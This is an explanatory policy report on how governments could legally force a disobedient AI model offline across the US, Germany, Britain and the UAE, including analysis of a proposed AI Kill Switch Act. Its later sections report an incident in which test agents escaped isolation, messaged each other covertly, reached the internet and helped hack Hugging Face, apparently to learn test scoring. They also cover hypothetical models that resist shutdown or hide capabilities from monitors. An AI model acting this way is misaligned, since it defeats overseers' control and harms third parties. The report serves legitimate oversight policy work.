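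US officials would first have to convince a very small group of people in Abu Dhabi. If the group agreed in the first few hours, the model could be off well within the 24-hour limit. If it refused, no Emirati court or lower official would be likely to close a state-linked data center against the president's wishes. In the United States, officials who failed to persuade a governor could still try a federal judge.

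## Can one government's order reach a data center in another country?

A government can forbid its own companies to run a model abroad, but it can't send officials to turn off the machines unless the host country agrees. A US order could stop servers in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi only if someone within reach of American courts could shut them down remotely, or if people at the site chose to obey. The host government can enforce an order at the site through its own police and courts.

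### Making rules and enforcing them

Under international law, a state has more authority to make rules for conduct abroad than to enforce them there. Voetelink (2022) explains in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* that a state can make such rules if it has a genuine connection with the matter. For example, it may regulate its own nationals anywhere and punish foreign acts that threaten its security. Some states also claim power over foreign conduct that has substantial effects on their territory, though this doctrine remains controversial. But a state's officials generally can't seize property or compel obedience on foreign soil without the other state's consent.

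A company usually has the nationality of the country whose law created it. The International Court of Justice relied on that test, together with the location of the registered office, in the *Barcelona Traction* case in 1970. A US developer that rents racks in Frankfurt in its own name is therefore still an American company. But if it sets up a German company to hold the lease and the servers, that company is German, even if the US developer owns every share.

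Most US sanctions bind American citizens, companies formed under US law and anyone in the United States. Some, such as those on Cuba, also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, and those rules have caused many of the disputes with Europe over sanctions.

American judges can also punish a company at home for what it does abroad. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court confirmed that a federal court can order someone under its authority to act, or stop acting, in another country. If the developer ignored an injunction covering a data center in Frankfurt, a judge could fine it in the United States.

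### Stopping a foreign site from the United States

An order to a US company could take effect abroad in three ways:

| Method | What the US company does | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration | Its engineers log in and stop the model | Local staff cut the connection or change the passwords |
| Instructions | Head office tells its staff or subsidiary at the site to turn off the servers | A local court forbids it, or the staff work for another company |
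| Withdrawn services | It cuts off cloud services, software or technical support | The site can run without them |

Withdrawing services may have little effect on a system that is already running. In August 1982, during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, the Texas company Dresser Industries cut off its French subsidiary's access to a technical database in Pittsburgh. The subsidiary lost information it needed for new work but could still ship the compressors it had finished.

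The developer in the test case would refuse to use any of these methods. A US court might appoint an engineer to log in instead, if officials could obtain the passwords. It is unclear whether that would amount to enforcing US law on German soil. In 2000, FBI agents in Seattle secretly recorded two Russian suspects' passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. A US judge allowed the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Germany would have a stronger objection to a shutdown than Russia had to the copying, because stopping a server interferes with it more.

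All three methods are weakest when a local company runs the machines. The operator of the Frankfurt building has no duty to obey the US government or its tenant's head office. If the operator belonged to an American group, the parent company could try to instruct it. The owners of a GmbH, the usual form of private company in Germany, can give its managers binding instructions, but the managers must not carry out unlawful ones. Some American companies have deliberately loosened their control. Amazon has built a separate cloud in the German state of Brandenburg that is designed to keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the company.

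### The Fruehauf trailers

A French court dealt with a conflict of this kind in 1965. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students, the French truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France, which it planned to export to China. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and the United States had an embargo on China. After US authorities began investigating, the American side of the group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract.

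Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the deal and threatened to sue. Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, and cancelling could have cost Fruehauf-France more than five million francs in damages. If Fruehauf-France had collapsed, more than 600 French employees would have lost their jobs. The company's French directors, who were in the minority, went to court.

The commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. The American owners argued that judges had no right to override the majority shareholders, but the Paris appeals court upheld the appointment. It reasoned that a judge should put the company's interests ahead of the personal interests of some shareholders, even if they held most of the shares.

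The French courts used ordinary company law to take control away from the people who wanted to obey the US embargo, so they did not have to decide whether the embargo was lawful. A court could do the same for a developer's French subsidiary if a shutdown order threatened to ruin it, but a two-day halt to one model would probably not do enough damage. Even if a court appointed an administrator, only engineers in the United States might be able to restart the model.

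### The Sensor ruling

The pipeline dispute produced a more direct ruling on US jurisdiction. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The new rules covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and some that merely used American technology. *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations* (Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, 1983) gives the example of John Brown Engineering, a British company whose only American connection was a technology agreement with General Electric.

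Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company with an American parent. It had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. When the new rules appeared, Sensor said that it could no longer deliver. The buyer sued, and a court in The Hague decided *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* on 17 September 1982. The court considered whether international law allowed the United States to regulate the sale on any of three grounds:

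- Nationality. Sensor was Dutch, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries treated companies formed under Dutch law as Dutch.
- Security. The United States was pursuing a foreign policy goal, which did not justify regulating a foreign company.
- Effects. Selling equipment from outside the United States to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect on American territory.

The court rejected Sensor's defense that the US rules had made delivery impossible. It ordered the company to deliver the geophones or pay a penalty for each day of delay.

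The United States would have a better argument on the second and third grounds if a model in Frankfurt were attacking American hospitals. The attack would threaten US security and have direct effects in the United States. A German court might then accept that the United States could forbid the activity, and might excuse a German company that broke a contract by complying. But the court would not have to enforce the American order. If the model had only disobeyed its developer, the US argument would be almost as weak as it was in *Sensor*.

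Other European governments acted without waiting for the courts. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order four companies to ship their goods, and France used its requisition law to do the same. The United States suspended several European companies' access to American exports, then lifted the pipeline sanctions in November. The British Act is still in force, so ministers could use it to forbid the London building's operator from obeying a US shutdown order that damaged British trade.

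### A modern test with cloud services

A Dutch court can also act against an American cloud company's European subsidiary within days, according to *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023). The United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, which had Russian owners, on 6 April 2022. The bank went bankrupt on 22 April, and its court-appointed trustees asked Microsoft for access to the bank's cloud records. Microsoft refused, citing US and EU sanctions.

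On 3 May a judge in Amsterdam ordered Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to provide access and forbade it to destroy the data. The penalty for disobeying was €10 million for each day or violation, up to €100 million. The judge thought it unlikely that helping the trustees would break the sanctions, so the ruling didn't settle what should happen when US and Dutch law clearly conflict. It does show that a European court can give orders to a US company's European subsidiary even when the US company controls the cloud service.

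### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, explains that the statute applies only to laws listed in its annex. The first list covered US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, according to the law firm Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021). The EU updated the list in 2018, after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and it now covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

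The EU's blocking statute bars companies formed in the EU from obeying the foreign laws it lists, even indirectly, unless the European Commission allows them to because refusing would cause serious harm. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign rulings based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. The statute covers a US developer's German subsidiary but not the developer itself.

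In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the statute to Telekom Deutschland, which had ended the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The court held that a company can violate the statute even if no US official has told it to act. If the evidence suggests a company ended a contract to comply with a listed law, the company has to prove it had another reason. But judges must also consider whether forcing it to keep the contract would harm it disproportionately.

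The statute would not cover an AI shutdown order today, because its annex does not list US export control law or the general sanctions law on which such an order would probably rest. The Frankfurt operator could therefore obey the US order without breaking the statute, although it might break its contract with the developer.

The Commission can add laws to the annex, but probably not in time for an emergency. The 2018 update came into force two months after the Commission adopted it. The Commission has been no faster in a current dispute over sanctions that the United States imposed on the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October 2026. On 20 October, the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asked the Commission to activate the statute at once, warning that technology companies serving the court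 risked US penalties. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged it to act before a temporary US licence expired. On 4 December, the EU's justice commissioner still gave no clear answer about whether the Commission would activate the statute, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

A foreign law can influence European companies even when it is listed in the EU's blocking statute. Mas Palacios (2021), in *Building Resilience Against Secondary Sanctions in an Increasingly Polarized World*, describes a general consensus that the statute has failed, and many companies would rather risk a European fine than lose access to American banks.

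### What the CLOUD Act can and can't do

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to give US investigators access to data stored abroad. In 2016, a federal appeals court had ruled that a US warrant did not cover emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to preserve, back up or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is. Investigators still need a warrant or another suitable legal order.

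In the test case, officials might use the Act to get logs from Frankfurt, which could help them prove that the model was dangerous. But the Act only requires companies to keep and hand over information, so officials couldn't use it to stop a program, delete a model or turn off a server.

The Act offers a useful test, which depends on who controls the data, regardless of where it is. Applied to shutdowns, the same test would cover a US developer that could stop its Frankfurt servers remotely, but not an Emirati operator that ran the machines without American help.

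### When Washington orders a halt and the host objects

In Frankfurt, a US order would bind the developer but not the building's operator. If an engineer in the United States stopped the model remotely, a German objection would not restart it. German customers could ask a local court to order the developer's subsidiary to restore the service, and the US order might be a poor defense, as it was for Sensor. But the subsidiary might not be able to comply without its parent's help.

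If the developer kept the model running, Washington could only put pressure on the operator from outside. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, argue that a state can generally deny foreign companies access to its own markets, but has a much weaker legal basis for fining them over conduct with little connection to its territory. The threat of sanctions can be enough to make a company comply. Voetelink notes that the offshore company Allseas suspended work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost overnight to avoid US sanctions. No German court would make the Frankfurt operator obey Washington, but the operator might choose to comply if it had valuable American business.

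The US position is weaker still in Abu Dhabi, because an Emirati company runs the site. A US order to the developer could end its support, but the operator could keep the model running if it had a working copy and didn't need the developer's systems. Washington could also base an argument on the site's American chips, since buyers often agree to follow US export rules. Voetelink thinks this consent may explain why allies usually tolerate those rules abroad.

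The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) rejected that reasoning. The Communities, forerunners of the EU, argued that goods have no nationality and that a private contract cannot give a government jurisdiction it otherwise lacks. On either view, the United States could deny future chips to an operator that broke a licence condition, but the breach would not entitle American officials to enter the building. If the UAE formally ordered the operator to keep the servers on, that order would prevail there.

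### When the host orders a halt and Washington objects

A German police order would bind the operator of a data center in Frankfurt, whoever owned the company, and a US objection would not suspend the order. An American parent company might come under pressure to resist, but the operator would still have to comply. The US government could forbid the AI developer to cooperate, but the operator could still cut power to the racks. A valid Emirati order would have the same effect in Abu Dhabi.

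A US law forbids Americans, and foreign companies they control, from taking part in certain foreign boycotts. It is somewhat like the EU's Blocking Statute, but it would not normally apply to a shutdown for safety reasons, because that is not a boycott.

The host government could enforce its order only within its own borders. The developer could restart the same model in Virginia, and Germany or the UAE would need American help to stop it there. US courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penal laws, and in 2017 a federal judge in California blocked US enforcement of the Canadian order on Google's worldwide search results. The host could still fine the developer's local subsidiary or, if its law allowed, seize the servers on its territory.

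## Would a law written for AI shutdowns work better?

A law written for AI could give US officials clear legal grounds to stop a model that has acted against its developer's instructions but has not yet hurt anyone. The leading proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let them order a developer to shut down its model the same day. But the Act would not bind most companies that run data centers, and it might not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the incident the Act's supporters cite most often.

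### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At the estimated $48 million a day, $100 million would pay for about two days of computing on the largest campus. The system is also covered only if the company operates the system or a product built on it, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

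The revenue test could exclude new models because they earned nothing the year before. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have failed the test unless officials treated all the Claude models as one technology. The test also leaves out smaller companies that run powerful models, probably including the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' hacking scenario.

A cloud company might count as operating a developer's model if it sells access to the model from its own servers, as Amazon does, but not if it only rents out machines. A colocation operator would not count either.

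Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

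- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

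Only the second requires harm. The model in the test case is already acting against its instructions, so officials could probably issue an order without waiting for damage. Almost no existing US law would let them do that.

Perez criticizes the bill for covering completed incidents but not imminent harm. This gap matters less for a disobedient model, because the disobedience is itself an incident, but it matters a great deal for a model that people might misuse. Homeland Security probably could not have used this bill to take Fable 5 offline in June, because the model had not pursued a goal of its own.

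The fourth kind of incident may also be too broad. The bill gives examples, such as a model ignoring instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. Officials who wanted to act against a particular developer could probably find some unintended behavior to cite.

### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement or a judge's. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could require any measure companies had to prepare for, including a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this by audit, inspection or other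 technical means, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

| Step | Deadline | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | It stays in force |
| Secretary answers | Five days after the request | It stays in force unless the Secretary changes it; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order | 60 days after the order | It stays in force unless the court suspends it |

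A company that used all the time allowed for the first two steps would wait a week for its answer. The bill does not expressly require the company to ask the Secretary first, so it could try going straight to court.

The order would have no automatic end date, and Perez points out that the bill sets no conditions for restarting the model. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the bill also doesn't protect companies from lawsuits for obeying an order.

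A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The $20 million maximum is far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000, but less than half the value of a day's computing on the largest campus. The Secretary could impose a fine only after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard, so the developer in the test case would owe nothing in the first 24 hours.

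The bill's provision on lawsuits may be more useful. If a company violated the order or was about to, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order. The government would no longer need to show fraud, hacking or a public nuisance. A judge could then issue a restraining order, which might also bind the Virginia cloud provider.

The bill would help less in Texas, because it gives officials no power to enter the campus and turn off the machines. Even the inspection clause applies only after a company has confirmed that it obeyed. An order could tell the developer to stop its model at all five sites, but the order would not bind the building operators in Frankfurt and London or the company running the Abu Dhabi site.

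### Where the bill stands

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected chair of their caucus on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends. Otherwise the bill will lapse, and he will have to reintroduce it in January.

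Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Still, AI safety is one of the few subjects on which the parties might cooperate, and the bill has a Republican co-sponsor.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

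In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. Perez recounts, from the company's report and an outside investigation, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and got onto the open internet, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

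Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Until then, Homeland Security would not have known whom to send an order to.

OpenAI could also have argued that the bill did not apply. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the company said this one occurred during an internal evaluation. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the exemption covered the whole evaluation, including what the agents did outside that environment. The government has the better argument, since nobody at OpenAI had planned a test on Hugging Face's computers, but a court might take some time to settle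 the question.

The requirement to offer the system to others creates another gap. The agents ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and an unreleased model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI could not have earned $500 million from selling the unreleased model. Officials might argue that its sales of other models made it a covered company, and that its duties then extended to every model above the cost threshold. The wording allows that argument but seems to require the company to offer and earn money from the same technology.

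CISA could close only one of these gaps. The bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, so it could try to include unreleased models. But it can't change the definition of a covered incident, which contains the testing exemption. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, so the sponsors probably didn't write the exemption with this case in mind. They could still amend the exemption so that it doesn't cover tests in which a system reaches computers its developer has no permission to use.

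### Other American bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would have required developers to build a way for people to shut down their systems in an emergency, Giella reported. This requirement resembles the first half of Lieu's bill. The button would help an official only if the developer was willing to use it or another law could force the developer to do so.

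Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before understanding the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). One senator's objection shows little about how the full Senate would have voted.

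The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers oversight of leading developers. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. Better reports and audits could help officials prove that a model was dangerous. The limits on states probably wouldn't affect a governor's power to take over a data center in a disaster.

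Two other bills would act at different stages. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. If such standards had been in use in July, Hugging Face might have learned much sooner whose agents were attacking it. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act aims to prevent an emergency and does not provide a way to end one. It would forbid anyone to develop systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator was running, according to Senator Sanders's office.

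### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea already has a shutdown provision, in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has "good cause" not to.

The Korean provision has advantages over Lieu's bill. It lets officials act before an incident, sets no cost or revenue test, covers those who use AI as well as those who develop it, and has no exemption for testing. But it would not cover a model that was only stealing money, and it probably does not cover a company that only supplies a building and electricity.

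Its biggest weakness is that companies don't have to prepare for a shutdown. The science ministry can only recommend that they adopt shutdown measures, so a company that had never built a shutdown switch might claim that as good cause for refusing an order. Perez also doubts that the provision would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the central government and creates no dedicated body to use it. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

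### What forty AI instruments leave out

Perez's survey of AI governance covers laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, and laws that only prohibit certain AI-generated material. An instrument counts as having a binding stopping requirement if it lets officials order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires the ability to halt to be part of the system. Suspending a single user does not count. Seven of the forty qualify:

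| Instrument | Main stopping provision |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems need a stop function; officials can take systems and models off the market |
| California AI Transparency Act | A developer must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labeling of AI-made content |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies must stop generating illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
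| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Companies must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat |
| South Korea's informatization act | Agencies can request an emergency shutdown |
| South Korea's AI act | The minister can order a company to end a violation |
| Vietnam's AI law | Companies must respond to serious incidents; agencies can require a suspension |

The count depends partly on method, because Perez counts 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none of them has a stopping requirement. Counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28. Under either count, none of the instruments covers servers, chips or electricity, provides for stopping a system in several places at once, sets out the order in which to do it, or specifies who may approve a restart. The EU law requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't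 define that state.

A legal power may not be enough without the means to use it. Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

The pattern reversed for systems that acted largely on their own, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This supports the part of Lieu's bill that makes companies build a switch, but only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The figures are a rough guide at best, because two language models did the initial classification and agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible.

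### The main objections

Critics worry that someone could steal the codes to a built-in switch, or impersonate an official, and turn off a model that hospitals and banks depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock people out.

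Misuse is a real danger, but developers can already take their models offline, as Anthropic did in June. Lieu's bill would require them to keep that ability without giving the government remote control over the models. Perez argues that a shutdown system should verify who sent a command and whether they had the authority to send it, and should work independently of the AI. Such a system would also help if a model changed the passwords. The bill also partly addresses accidental damage by requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could switch to a backup.

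Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead. He told NBC News that AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the debate showed how little some people understood the technology (Giella). The July incident partly supports him. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and better monitoring at OpenAI might have caught them earlier. But the agents had already done the first of the two things Gates described when they broke into another company's computers. Monitoring also doesn't help much if a developer sees the warning and disagrees about what it means.

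Some critics worry more about who would decide. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the choice would belong to the Trump administration. That concern has some basis, since a judge found in March that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The report to Congress and review by the D.C. Circuit would make abuse riskier, but both would come only after the model was offline. A short time limit on shutdown orders would be a simple improvement.

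The most serious practical objection is that these bills specify who gives the order but little about how to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues make this criticism of current proposals generally. CISA could fill in some of the details for developers through its rules and the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but it could not easily extend these to ordinary data center operators. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down. An unsuccessful British amendment would have required data centers to install equipment and hold drills.

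Perez proposes giving officials emergency power over cloud providers, model hosts, and the services that connect agents to their tools. Every company needed for a shutdown would have to follow a plan agreed before the system went into use. An order would state the activity to stop, the reasons, and the conditions for restarting, and it would expire soon unless officials renewed it. Under such a law, officials could go directly to the Virginia cloud provider. Lawmakers could also include colocation operators.

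A developer with its own data center campus could still refuse a shutdown order. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization, so officials could halt them by withholding renewal. But the law would have to specify who controls the renewals, and machines already running without the feature would be unaffected.
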